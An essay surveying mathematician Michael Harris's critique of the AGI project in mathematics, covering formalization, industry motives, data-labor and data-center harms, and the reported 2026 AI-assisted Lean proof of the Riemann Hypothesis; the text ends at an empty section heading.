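# Michael Harris on artificial general intelligence and AI existential risk

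## Who Michael Harris is and what he is arguing against

Michael Harris is a number theorist at Columbia University who writes about how artificial intelligence is affecting mathematics. His main outlet is Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter he began in the summer of 2021. There and in essays for a wider public, he argues that artificial general intelligence is a commercial and political project that its promoters present as inevitable, and that mathematicians are free to refuse their assigned role in it. He also co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement of values and recommendations on AI and mathematics.

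Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do, though there is no agreed definition. Superintelligence would be an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, and some people who expect superintelligence fear it would cause one or the other. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the limits that people intend. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of this way of thinking, trace much of it to a cluster of movements they call TESCREAL. Harris uses "existential" in a different sense. When he started his newsletter, he called the stakes of mechanization existential because they concern what mathematics is and how mathematicians understand themselves.

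In mathematics, formalization means rewriting a proof in a logical language so exact that a computer can check every step. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that does the checking. Harris's slides for a course he taught in autumn 2020, *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, give the usual reason for wanting one, which is that some proofs are too long or complex for human experts to check for errors.

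Harris made his name in the Langlands program, a set of conjectures connecting number theory with the mathematics of symmetry. He and Richard Taylor proved one of its central statements, the local Langlands conjecture for general linear groups, in a 2001 book. He was asking who benefits from mathematics before he became interested in AI. His book for general readers, *Mathematics without Apologies* (2015), discusses at length the claim that mathematics is "useful", which he distrusts when the person making it does not say useful to whom. One chapter, he recalled in the August 2026 newsletter post *News, rumors, gossip*, deals with what it means to train mathematicians who then go to work for hedge funds.

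That interest was already public in January 2021, when Harris (2021) asked in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* whether machine verification would soon be obligatory, as some colleagues were "already cheerfully predicting". The newsletter followed within months. He gave his reasons for writing it early in 2022 in *Replies to my fan mail*, a post answering Lean users who had complained about him on their discussion board. His first reason was to keep his prose in shape by writing about 3,000 words every two weeks. He also wanted to combat the caricature, common among humanities scholars, of mathematics as a cold business of rules, and to put mechanization in its social and historical setting.

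Harris also had a grievance against *Quanta*, a science magazine. He had let a journalist quote him there on condition that the article include his sentence saying that mathematicians value a kind of understanding that the market does not price. The magazine cut the sentence and later rejected a column he had built around it. He suspects that the column did not fit the story *Quanta* wanted to tell about technology, but he cites nothing that settles whether this was the reason. He conceded that the sentence was "abusive", since he had claimed to speak for all pure mathematicians.

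### What he thinks a proof is for

Harris says the word that best describes his reaction to formalization is "boredom", though it is easy to mistake for fear of computers. In *The Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism*, he describes the definition he rejects, in which a proof is a sequence of formulas in a symbolic language, each either an axiom or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier ones, and a theorem is the last line. He doesn't object to people valuing proofs of this kind, only to their telling everyone else that this is what mathematics consists of. For Harris, a proof is a social process, the start of a conversation among people who want to understand something.

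He illustrates this with a bad morning when he read in a new preprint that a result contradicted a theorem he had published more than thirty years before. The line came at the end of nearly a hundred dense pages, which relied on more than a hundred other publications. Harris could not hope to check all that, and he no longer remembered his own argument. A general principle of the subject, that a certain parameter always stays within bounds, helped him see that the preprint was using proof by contradiction. The proof relied on his theorem being true and showed that the opposite of the desired result would contradict it. Harris worked this out from a rule of thumb, without using the formal definition of proof.

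It is a good story about how mathematicians read. As an argument against formalism it is weaker. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad, whose statement of the view Harris was attacking, had already allowed that mathematicians may use any psychological process they like; his claim was that these processes are reliable only so far as they track the existence of a formal derivation. Harris's rule of thumb could pass that test. (He later withdrew the word "militant", which he had applied to Avigad's statement, and apologized for misrepresenting him.)

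Harris added that he found it hard to imagine an AI reaching the right reading by the same common-sense reasoning. That doubt now looks less justified. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, from August 2026, he quoted Timothy Chow, who was astonished that language models produce high-level, usually correct proofs, apparently without consulting a proof assistant.

### Why AI companies want mathematics

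Harris argues that the AI industry has no use for mathematical understanding. His June 2026 essay "Knowledge Collapse", in Boston Review, describes companies that see mechanizing reasoning as the main obstacle to AGI, and mathematics as "the purest form of reasoning". A machine need not understand or enjoy anything to overcome that obstacle. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, a column for his university's news site, Harris (2026) wrote more soberly that the industry has committed extraordinary resources to the idea that mechanizing theorem proving is the key to a more general capability for reasoning.

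Mathematics also attracts AI developers for a technical reason. A computer can often check a mathematical answer, so a developer can reward a model for being right without paying a person to grade it, and a proof assistant can reject a false step that a language model has written with complete confidence. How much this checking matters in training is disputed, and Harris printed both sides in August 2026. A comment by Anthropic's model Claude attributed the models' mathematical ability to large-scale practice on problems with verifiable answers. Tony Feng, a mathematician with long experience of the leading models, thinks that to a first approximation the ability arises from statistical pattern matching at huge scale. Harris complained that trade secrecy keeps outsiders from finding out.

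Some backers have been frank about money. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for a $20 million center for formal mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University. In the opening speech, which Harris quotes at length, Hoskinson talked of creating "a marketplace for deduction", on the grounds that checking software and checking a proof are essentially the same problem. But one donor's speech is not evidence of what DeepMind or OpenAI want. A mathematician at Google, commenting on Harris's August 2026 post, called it a misconception that the labs want to "solve math" as a marketing gimmick, and said the idea did not match their experience of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even if the commenter is right, this does not refute Harris's main claim, since a company may sincerely regard mathematics as a step towards AGI without seeking publicity.

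Harris dates the industry's ambition to a 2019 prediction by Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, that a superhuman mathematician would emerge by 2029. Many people who liked computers thought this was wild. Buzzard (2021), a number theorist at Imperial College London and one of Lean's best-known champions, promised to eat his hat if a computer, by itself, proved any open problem of interest to mainstream pure mathematicians within ten years. It took less than five. By the summer of 2026, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales were citing the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as a result whose rightful author was an AI. Szegedy's deadline is still to come, but his forecast now looks much better than Buzzard's. In August 2026, OpenAI held a workshop for mathematicians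 that, according to the participant Daniel Litt, started from the premise that AI "will become robustly superhuman at mathematics".

### From Toronto to the graded workshop

Szegedy and Buzzard were forecasting, but Harris wanted to know who had decided that this should happen. He had a chance to ask other mathematicians in October 2022, at a symposium in Toronto in honor of the Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh. Harris was one of the organizers, as Peter Woit noted in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*. The symposium started from a thought experiment of Venkatesh's, in which a machine teaches itself high school and college mathematics, works through every exercise in a standard series of graduate textbooks, and the next morning is sent out to mathematicians everywhere. The question was what would happen over the following decade.

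Harris collected the participants' reactions in *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022) and opened with two points of his own. He welcomed Venkatesh's attention to value because it let people see mathematics as a way of life, rather than as the production of theorems for a hypothetical market, which he calls the neoliberal picture. He also thought the most immediate danger was automated teaching, not automated research. His argument was economic and did not depend on superintelligence. Universities employ most mathematicians to teach, so if software did the teaching, they would no longer need graduate assistants or most of their faculty, however good or bad the software was at proving theorems.

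Others at the symposium were more cheerful but moved partway towards his view. Avigad, who had often said that "it's just technology; we are still in charge", granted there were good reasons for concern. He compared the situation to smartphones, which are here to stay and whose harms people might have anticipated better. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney who had worked with DeepMind, said the tech world likes to ask what will happen, while this meeting had asked "what do we want to happen?" He took that to be one of the main points of Harris's newsletter.

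Eight months later Harris watched a three-day online workshop that the US National Academies held in June 2023. He thought the participants had forgotten the question. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) records the workshop. Harris devoted most of five posts to it, all titled "(My) shallow thoughts about deep learning", and graded the talks on context, access, externalities, democracy and "cluefulness".

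He used "context" to mean attention to "the deep motivations of governments and corporations", including the temptation to exaggerate a development in order to attract investment. In 2026 he said he would now add attention to signs from financial markets about whether the industry's business model can last. Cluefulness, the one sarcastic term, measured whether speakers noticed what was going on around them. He wrote that when mathematicians have set their hearts on ignoring something, "nothing is too loud to break through their wall of silence". The other three are ordinary words, and his later writing suggests what they mean here. Access would cover who can use the tools and on what terms. By July 2026, some doctoral students were paying $200 a month for the best models. Externalities are costs that fall on people who are not party to a deal, such as those who live near data centers, and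 democracy concerns who gets a say.

He reported that the mathematicians did badly on all five. Most of them spoke of AI as something that had happened to mathematics, as if nobody had caused it. The computer scientists, in "striking contrast", were fully aware that people were building the technology for particular purposes.

The published proceedings of the opening session offer a check on whether the grade for context is fair. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, gave a history of automated reasoning from Aristotle to present-day logic solvers and closed with an open question about language models. In the discussion he remarked on the fearmongering that often surrounds AI, but in the summary he says nothing about what companies or governments want. Williamson, the mathematician in the session, said that both mathematicians and computer scientists have a vital part in steering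 AI "deliberately and carefully" and warned the audience to beware the "hype machine". The warning was about misconceptions of what deep learning can do, and Williamson did not connect it to investors, so it deserves partial credit at most. Even so, the mathematician did better than the computer scientist in this session, which is the reverse of Harris's pattern.

The closing remarks fit his verdict much better. Jordan Ellenberg, a number theorist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, summed up the three days under the headings of translation, exploration and understanding. He said he believed in historical incrementalism, the view that machines have long turned parts of mathematics into computation, freeing people to go further, and that the future will most likely resemble the past. The National Academies' summary of his speech doesn't mention who pays for the machines or why, although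 three of the nine planning committee members they list had posts at Meta, Intel or IBM. That doesn't show that industry influenced the program, but it makes the silence about motives odder and Harris's irritation easier to understand. The proceedings are a condensed summary, so they may omit an aside about corporate motives from either speaker's talk, and two sessions cannot overturn a judgment on the whole workshop. Still, the two sessions suggest that Harris distinguished too sharply between the two professions.

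### What he objects to

Harris has said from the beginning that he is unqualified to judge whether the industry has produced anything genuinely intelligent, and most of his case does not depend on the answer. In 2022 he wrote that he would be happy to finish one of his own research projects with the help of a deep learning system. He held back because he learned that a colleague who shared his reservations about such collaborations could not voice them, having signed a non-disclosure agreement with a Silicon Valley company. In the same post, he worried that power was accumulating in the hands of the people investing most in AI.

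Four years of progress in AI led Harris to concede more about what the models could do. In July 2026 he wrote that he had been devising questions he found "genuinely interesting" and believed current models would be able to answer, if he could overcome his "moral repugnance" at using them. His objection to the people in charge had only grown stronger. At that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, he was frustrated to hear AI discussed, as always, as a "massive exogenous force", when in his view a tiny group of very rich and powerful people were deciding how to organize society and spend its resources.

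Harris's argument depends on his being right about the companies, whose motives are much harder to check than a proof. A better model would not refute it, because he does not need the models to fail. He asks anyone who predicts a superintelligent mathematics machine where it will be built, how it will be powered, who will operate it, and who will build it and why.

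## The essay "Knowledge Collapse" and the case against the AGI story

In "Knowledge Collapse", which Boston Review published in June 2026, Harris brought together the questions of what mathematics is for and what the companies want from it. He opens with two Belgian mathematicians. Stefaan Vaes, receiving a prize from the queen, told her that mathematicians do their work because they like it. Pierre Deligne said he chose research when he learned that one could earn a living by playing. Harris asks how much longer anyone will be able to do so. He sorts the colleagues who are paying attention into "boomers", who welcome AI mathematics, and "doomers", who fear it will replace them. His doomers are not predicting human extinction. Both groups expect machines to take over, and mathematicians have been circulating an argument about the board game Go to explain why.

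### The argument from Go

People said that an AI could never solve Go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, solved it. Go is a game, mathematics is also a game, and therefore AI will "solve" mathematics. Harris rewrites this in logical symbols, so that he can explain formalization and refute the argument at the same time. Let Γ be the set of games, G be Go and M be mathematics. The steps that matter are then:

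- AlphaZero solves G.
- G is in Γ, and M is in Γ.
- Therefore some AI solves M.

The argument's validity depends only on its form, so M could just as well stand for Manitoba, and the last line does not follow. The argument needs another premise, that for any games X and Y in Γ, if some AI solves X, then some AI solves Y. Harris points out that the original argument does not state this premise. The remark about what people once said is not used in the deduction and is there to embarrass sceptics.

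The word "solve" is also unclear. AlphaZero plays Go better than any human, but to a game theorist, solving Go would mean knowing how the game ends under perfect play. No one knows what solving mathematics would mean.

All this shows that the argument is bad, but it leaves open whether AI will outdo mathematicians, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. For example, "Some birds fly, and sparrows are birds, so sparrows fly" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true.

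There is also a better argument for expecting superhuman mathematics. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself, and a proof assistant can similarly check mathematics automatically. The argument assumes that methods which succeed on one automatically checkable task tend to succeed on others. That is an empirical bet, which Harris can't refute with his symbols. He comes close to addressing it when he describes proof checkers as the industry's way of rejecting a model's hallucinations. But his complaint that checkers "do not make us wiser" is about the value of the results and doesn't affect how likely they are.

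### Understanding as a gift

Harris says that mathematicians choose the word "understanding" when they need a more respectable word than "playing". It appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals that his department sent to the National Science Foundation that year. He admits that nobody can say exactly what understanding is. Philosophers have recently described it as reconstructing the plan behind a proof, as having the abilities to reason successfully, and as a relation, which no single feature captures, between a person and a piece of mathematics.

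In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing time to prove that four colors are enough for any map. Hardly anyone doubted the result, but the British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that he could not reach his own understanding of an argument when part of it was hidden in a box. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres relied on more than 100,000 lines of code and exhausted its referees, so Hales and a team spent eleven years formalizing it. He then said that the referees' opinion of its correctness no longer mattered. Harris replies that nobody claimed formalization had made anyone wiser, a standard he takes from the Russian mathematician Yuri Manin.

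On this account, mathematicians want reasons. If the prime numbers follow a pattern, they want to know why, and if there is no pattern, they want to know why not. A reason can be a proof, a diagram or a new definition, but for Harris it counts as mathematics only if anyone can share it freely. That is what he means by calling mathematics a gift economy. He also considers it one of the few remaining kinds of unalienated labor, a phrase from the Marxist tradition, in which workers are alienated when the product and purpose of their work belong to somebody else.

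The picture is idealized, since universities pay for the gifts, mathematicians compete for priority and prizes, and some take their training to hedge funds. Harris's claim that mathematics has no trade secrets is better understood as a rule mathematicians try to uphold than as a description of everything they do. The rule still matters because mathematicians can't build on results that others keep private.

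### Intelligence on a meter

Harris contrasts the gift economy with a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at a BlackRock summit in March 2026. Altman described a future in which intelligence is a utility like water, and "people buy it from us on a meter". The remark is unusually direct evidence for Harris's view that the industry wants AGI as something to sell, though it comes from one executive talking to investors. Harris also cites a warning from Geordie Williamson, who has worked with DeepMind, that the industry's laboratories are not driven primarily by curiosity.

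Harris also cites an email that the company Handshake AI sent to his department in late January 2026. It offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read, interpret and summarize scientific papers. Harris calls this a textbook case of alienated labor. The results would belong to the client, whose name the experts would presumably never learn. He places the work on a spectrum with online piecework such as image tagging, for which some people have earned less than $2 an hour, and says that workers at both ends have the same relation to the finished product.

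Harris's comparison holds for ownership, but it overlooks that a professor who can delete the email is not in the same position as someone who tags images for a living. The offer is better evidence for a narrower point, that companies buy expert mathematical labor and that the public doesn't see who did it or for whom.

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and was still open when Harris wrote. It concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann assembled from infinite sums of the form 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and it states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the primes are in a certain sense scattered as randomly as possible among the whole numbers. Harris is not convinced that a proof would matter for internet encryption, as some people think, because computers had already confirmed the hypothesis far beyond what commerce needs.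 He concludes that the companies want a proof as a trophy. The million-dollar prize is less than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025, but the prestige attracts investment.

Harris doesn't consider that a company might also attack a famous problem to find out how good its model is. A problem that has gone unsolved for 167 years is a good test. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company wants to test its model or impress investors, since a successful test also impresses investors.

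### How much of the work was the machine's

By June the industry was advertising a series of results, and Harris doubted its claims about them more than the theorems themselves. His main example is First Proof, a set of ten research problems that a group of prominent mathematicians devised because they thought the industry was neglecting questions of that level. In February both OpenAI and Google DeepMind claimed to have solved most of them. The organizers criticized both companies for a lack of transparency, and DeepMind in particular for "undisclosed human guidance", which broke the rules. One organizer, Andrew Blumberg, told Harris that mathematicians tend to trust a colleague's proof because colleagues have reputations to lose, whereas a machine can keep producing wrong proofs indefinitely.

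In March, DeepMind's system Aletheia proved a theorem in algebraic geometry, and DeepMind presented the work as completely autonomous. Harris notes that the paper introducing Aletheia had twenty-eight authors, about a quarter of them mathematicians, and asks how much of the autonomy depended on hidden expert labor. The question is fair, but the number of authors doesn't answer it, because large engineering projects have many authors anyway.

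FrontierMath, which the essay never mentions, would have been a better example for Harris. The research group Epoch AI released this benchmark of very hard problems in November 2024. The public learned that OpenAI had paid for it only that December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch AI should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, and nobody has shown that it did. Still, mathematicians had worked for a client they didn't know about, which is very close to what Harris feared from Handshake.

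In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (August 2026), Harris suggested that mathematicians' deep involvement in training might explain why AI models are so good. He also printed the most direct answer to that suspicion, a private reply from the mathematician Tony Feng. Feng wrote that people overestimate how much of the models' ability comes from deliberate training. He said that most academics who work with the companies only give feedback or pursue side projects for fun, and that he had not imparted any of his own expertise when he trained models himself.

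Feng's testimony deserves weight because he has seen the work from inside and Harris has not. But it is one person's impression, and it covers academic collaborators better than anonymous contractors. Both men could be right if companies buy a good deal of expert labor but that labor contributes little to the models. Harris left the matter open and joked that only a philosopher-king with subpoena power could settle it.

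### October and November

Published replies to the essay are hard to find, as is any comment from Harris on the later proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The models' later performance is a better test of the essay's argument.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems (Grossman 2026, *Mathslopapocalypse*). Within a day it had retracted three and revised fourteen. That day it also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof implies that for many optimization problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists expect no fast method to exist. The proof came with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

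The Riemann Hypothesis remained unproven a little longer. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, though the attempt raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written.

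The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean.) They checked four things:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
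- Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted every step. Two of these carry a mathematical guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, against ever passing an invalid argument.

Harris had written that when mathematicians talk about becoming obsolete, they often treat an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as the point of no return. That proof arrived five months later. He had also suggested that the media made too much of an Erdős problem solved in May because Erdős's name works like a brand. The Riemann proof can't be discounted that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, on the difference: until then one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but people had named this one in advance. It is now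 very hard to doubt that the models can do mathematics at the highest level.

The evidence on autonomy is more complicated, and the less famous results matter more here. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a comparison by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge, an expert, had guided Claude repeatedly over months. Alpöge openly says that he steered the work towards the right analogy and that Claude then far outpaced him. The October results therefore involved very little human guidance while the model was working, but neither case shows how much human labor went into training. Harris's suspicion still applies to training, though its scope is much narrower than it was in June.

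Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should generalize to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making AI better. This is a restricted version of the premise missing from the Go argument, and the autumn's results are strong evidence for it. But AGI as people usually define it would also have to do work that nobody can definitely test, such as judging which questions are worth asking. To get from a proof in Lean to AGI, one must either assume that what holds of mathematics holds of everything else, which leaves the same gap as in the Go argument, or expect an AI that improves AI to develop the remaining abilities by itself. The second argument is serious, but it is a forecast about AI research, and a theorem about primes supports it only indirectly.

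The proof changes little about motive and ownership. Anyone could download the code, so in one sense Anthropic gave it away, but the company still owns the model that found it. This fits Altman's idea of selling intelligence on a meter, since a firm can give theorems away to show customers what its intelligence can do. Alpöge's account complicates the question of motive. He says the problem had been sacred to him since childhood, and he rejects the cynical reading of the announcement's timing. But an employee can love a problem for its own sake even if the employer wants the prestige of solving it.

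### A proof that nobody has read

Harris had also described a nightmare common among his colleagues, a million-line proof that marks the defeat of human understanding. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was seventeen times as long. Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had padded it as a joke. The true figure is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

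The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reacted much as a reader of Harris might, though it doesn't name him. It accused AI companies of putting technical validity above clarity and understanding, and of using such milestones as publicity for superintelligence. It also said that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. That point was weak when written and looked weaker a day later, since few theorems have been checked so thoroughly.

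Readability is no substitute. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general version of the hypothesis. Leo Torres notes that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the proof.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them understanding. By that definition, 17 million lines of Lean are not a proof. This is close to Harris's view of proof as a social process. But the definition doesn't make the result empty, because mathematicians have written many papers that assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and they can now drop the assumption whether or not anyone knows why it is true.

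Harris's distinction between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why still holds, and hardly anyone involved disputes it. The Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas, and Alpöge said he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly. Terence Tao's first impression was that the argument draws on much of the Langlands program, Harris's own field, so the machine was building on work that generations of mathematicians had freely shared.

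It is less clear that people must do the explaining. Harris holds that understanding depends on a shared culture, and that a commercial version would be a poor substitute. Yet if a model wrote a lucid two-hundred-page account of the proof, a number theorist who worked through it would seem to understand the theorem as well as if a colleague had written it. Harris could still reasonably ask who owned the model and whether the account represented its sources accurately, but those questions are separate from whether the reader understands the theorem.

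### What might collapse

The essay takes its title from an economics paper, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), which presents a theoretical model of what happens when people rely on AI agents for advice fitted to their own situation. According to the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a short summary of the work from MIT, good advice helps each person now, so each makes less effort to learn. That effort also adds to what the community knows, so shared knowledge declines over time. Harris quotes the extreme case, an equilibrium in which "all human knowledge is ultimately destroyed".

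Peterson (2025) had already used the term "knowledge collapse" for a different process in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*. Language models tend to produce what is typical of their training data, so relying heavily on them can narrow what the public knows even if people study as hard as ever.

Harris borrows the economists' warning without showing that their model fits mathematics. The model describes people who want a good decision and will accept one without learning anything. Harris says mathematicians want the learning, so they should be among the last to give it up. The Riemann proof has so far created a demand for study, and Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years. The warning applies more naturally to students, who may not begin years of training if a machine already has the answers.

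Harris thought another danger was more immediate, that referees would face a flood of plausible papers they could not check. Events have since supported him. He had asked how anyone would know that a formal proof expresses the same understanding as the written proof it accompanies, and by October this was a practical problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found, in a paper that Leo Torres summarizes, that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. In mid-November, more than a month after OpenAI's big release, Kevin Buzzard noted that many of the results in it had still not gone through the basic tests for a proof in Lean.

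## Present harms, extinction risk and the TESCREAL critique

"Knowledge Collapse" is about what mathematicians stand to lose. A year earlier, in July 2025, Harris had written about losses other people had already suffered. His *Empire of AI, an appreciation* discussed the journalist Karen Hao's critical history of OpenAI, particularly two chapters on the workers who label the industry's data and the places that house its computers. He wrote that these chapters made him feel physically ill and that he had to keep putting the book down. He complained that in his own profession, none of the recent reports on mathematicians' dealings with the new models, "even the least credulous", had asked what anyone had to sacrifice so that companies could build them.

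### Eleven cents and 169 liters

The first passage Harris quotes is about data annotation, the work of labeling images or text so that a model can learn from them. When Venezuela's economy collapsed, the country had a well-educated population with good internet connections and a desperate need for income. Scale AI, a company that sells annotated data, recruited heavily there. "They're the cheapest in the market," a former employee told Hao. Scale promised high earnings, then cut them once it dominated the market. One worker spent two hours on a tutorial and twenty tasks and earned eleven US cents. Another ignored the symptoms of a serious illness to keep working and nearly died. Hao reports that Scale did the same in other countries, and eight workers in North Africa said it had reduced their pay by more than a third within months.

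Harris presents the Venezuelan story as part of the harm done in building the generative models that made OpenAI famous, but by his own description, the passage is about labeling data for self-driving cars. Hao's book has a more relevant case from Kenya, where workers for an outsourcing company read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter. The Venezuelan story is still good evidence of how the annotation business treats people, but it is weaker evidence about the particular models that mathematicians use.

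The second passage is about Google's data centers in Chile. In Quilicura, Google advertises an "urban forest" that it began planting in 2019 to thank the community for hosting a data center. Hao found a plot smaller than the data center, too far from any bus line for residents to use, with a dozen stray dogs on it. In Cerrillos, the water activist group MOSACAT went through all 347 pages of Google's filing for another data center and found that Google planned to use an estimated 169 liters of fresh drinking water per second. Harris quoted Hao's statement that this could be more than a thousand times what the roughly 88,000 residents of Cerrillos consume.

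The claim is easy to check:

- 169 liters per second × 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 14.6 million liters per day
- 14.6 million liters ÷ 88,000 residents ≈ 166 liters per resident per day

That is close to ordinary household use in a city. The data center would have used about as much water as the residents did. If Hao's ratio were right, each resident would have used about a sixth of a liter a day, less than a glass, for drinking, cooking and washing. The mistake came from confusing liters with cubic meters, which differ by a factor of a thousand. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, drew attention to it in late 2025, and Hao acknowledged the error. Harris added a note to his post in May 2026 but left the figure unchanged.

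A good deal of the complaint survives. A single building that doubles a town's demand for drinking water during a drought is a serious matter, even if 169 liters was a peak rate and average use would have been lower. Hao also told an interviewer, in remarks Harris reproduces, that Bloomberg had found two-thirds of the new data centers going into places already short of water. (In the same interview she said that cooling water has to be fresh, which is too strong. Google has cooled a data center in Finland with seawater for years.)

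Google never built the Cerrillos center to that design. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed its permit, and the company said it would restart the application with air cooling. This outcome could have supported Harris's argument better than the thousandfold figure. He often insists that people decide how technology gets built, and here some local residents read a long document and helped to change the decision.

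### Retroactive complicity

Harris wrote the post after yet another conversation in which someone pointed out that mathematicians' use of the models would add almost nothing to whatever damage companies did in building them. He accepts that this is correct but calls it "a cop out". He argues that any research that builds on the models is "retroactively complicit in the colonialism on which these models were themselves built". He takes the word colonialism from Hao and from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that harvesting data continues an old pattern of conquest and extraction.

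Retroactive complicity is hard to define. A mathematician who asks a model about a lemma today did not cause anyone to be underpaid five years ago. Perhaps the wrong lies in benefiting from the underpayment. Buying a stolen bicycle is wrong because the buyer keeps another person's property and gives thieves a reason to steal more. But if a mathematician refuses to use a chatbot, no worker in Venezuela gets the missing wages, and giving companies a reason to underpay more workers is a future harm, which Harris has just agreed is tiny.

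He also concedes that the ethical position is no different from that of people who use other tools that centuries of colonialism made possible, such as Substack, which publishes his newsletter. This is honest, but since he goes on using Substack, complicity alone can't be a reason to refuse AI. It can support a more modest demand, and he makes one in this post when he asks whether mathematicians can be counted on "at least to acknowledge" the environmental and social harms when they talk about AI.

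Harris gives a better answer in a footnote, where he takes back part of the concession. He says that we can't assume the added harm is small, which "should not be taken for granted", because AI for mathematics is hard to separate from the industry's plan to develop mathematical reasoning in pursuit of AGI, a goal he calls "ambiguously defined". He credits the point to Rodrigo Ochigame. He also expects cuts in public funding to send more mathematics graduates into the tech industry, where their jobs will come with all the harms that Hao describes.

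"Knowledge Collapse" supplies the missing step. If mathematical trophies attract investment, as Harris argues there, then mathematicians contribute to the industry mainly through their reputation, which isn't captured by counting the electricity their queries use. A famous mathematician's praise could help pay for a data center. This is the most persuasive form of the complicity argument, but it covers fewer people. It applies to those who advise companies, write their benchmarks or appear in their announcements, and hardly at all to a student who checks a calculation in private. Nobody has measured how much of the investment depends on mathematics, and investors may care much more about the coding tools that companies also sell.

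### What Harris says about extinction

Neither the post on Hao's book nor "Knowledge Collapse" discusses human extinction or alignment, and neither mentions Gebru, Torres or TESCREAL. The same is true of his June 2026 university column and of *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, where "Rationalism" means the philosophical doctrine, not the movement in the acronym. Any comparison between his case and that of Gebru and Torres is therefore an inference from his arguments.

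Harris came close to the subject in 2021, when he started his newsletter and wrote that most arguments for AI, taken to their logical conclusions, seem to imply that "humanity is getting close to its use-by date". He promised to introduce readers to some enthusiastic proponents of the idea in a future review of Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine*, a book about transhumanists. He worried about the effect of such ideas on people who hear them. He did not want to lead anyone to despair, and thought the prophets of mechanized mathematics should be less relaxed about that danger.

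In *Replies to my fan mail*, early in 2022, Harris was putting off a review of *Human Compatible*, a book on AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He called the book "serious and challenging" and valued it for showing how people "in a position to do something about it" view the inevitability and desirability of technological change. This suggests that he was reading Russell more to learn about the field's attitudes than to understand a technical problem.

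The dangers Harris does name come from the people in charge of AI systems. In August 2026 he wrote that he was thoroughly convinced that formalized mathematics would accompany the development of autonomous weapons and reliable mass surveillance. For Harris, alignment would not help with that, and a weapon that did what its operators wanted would worry him at least as much as one that did not.

Some of his colleagues worry about disobedience too. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, has written a taxonomy of "omnicidal futures" with the AI researcher Andrew Critch, covering ways AI could cause the death of everyone or almost everyone. One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported persuading about twenty people they knew personally to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. According to the post, when mathematicians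 talk of doom they mostly mean the threat to their jobs, as Harris does when he writes about doomers.

### The seven letters

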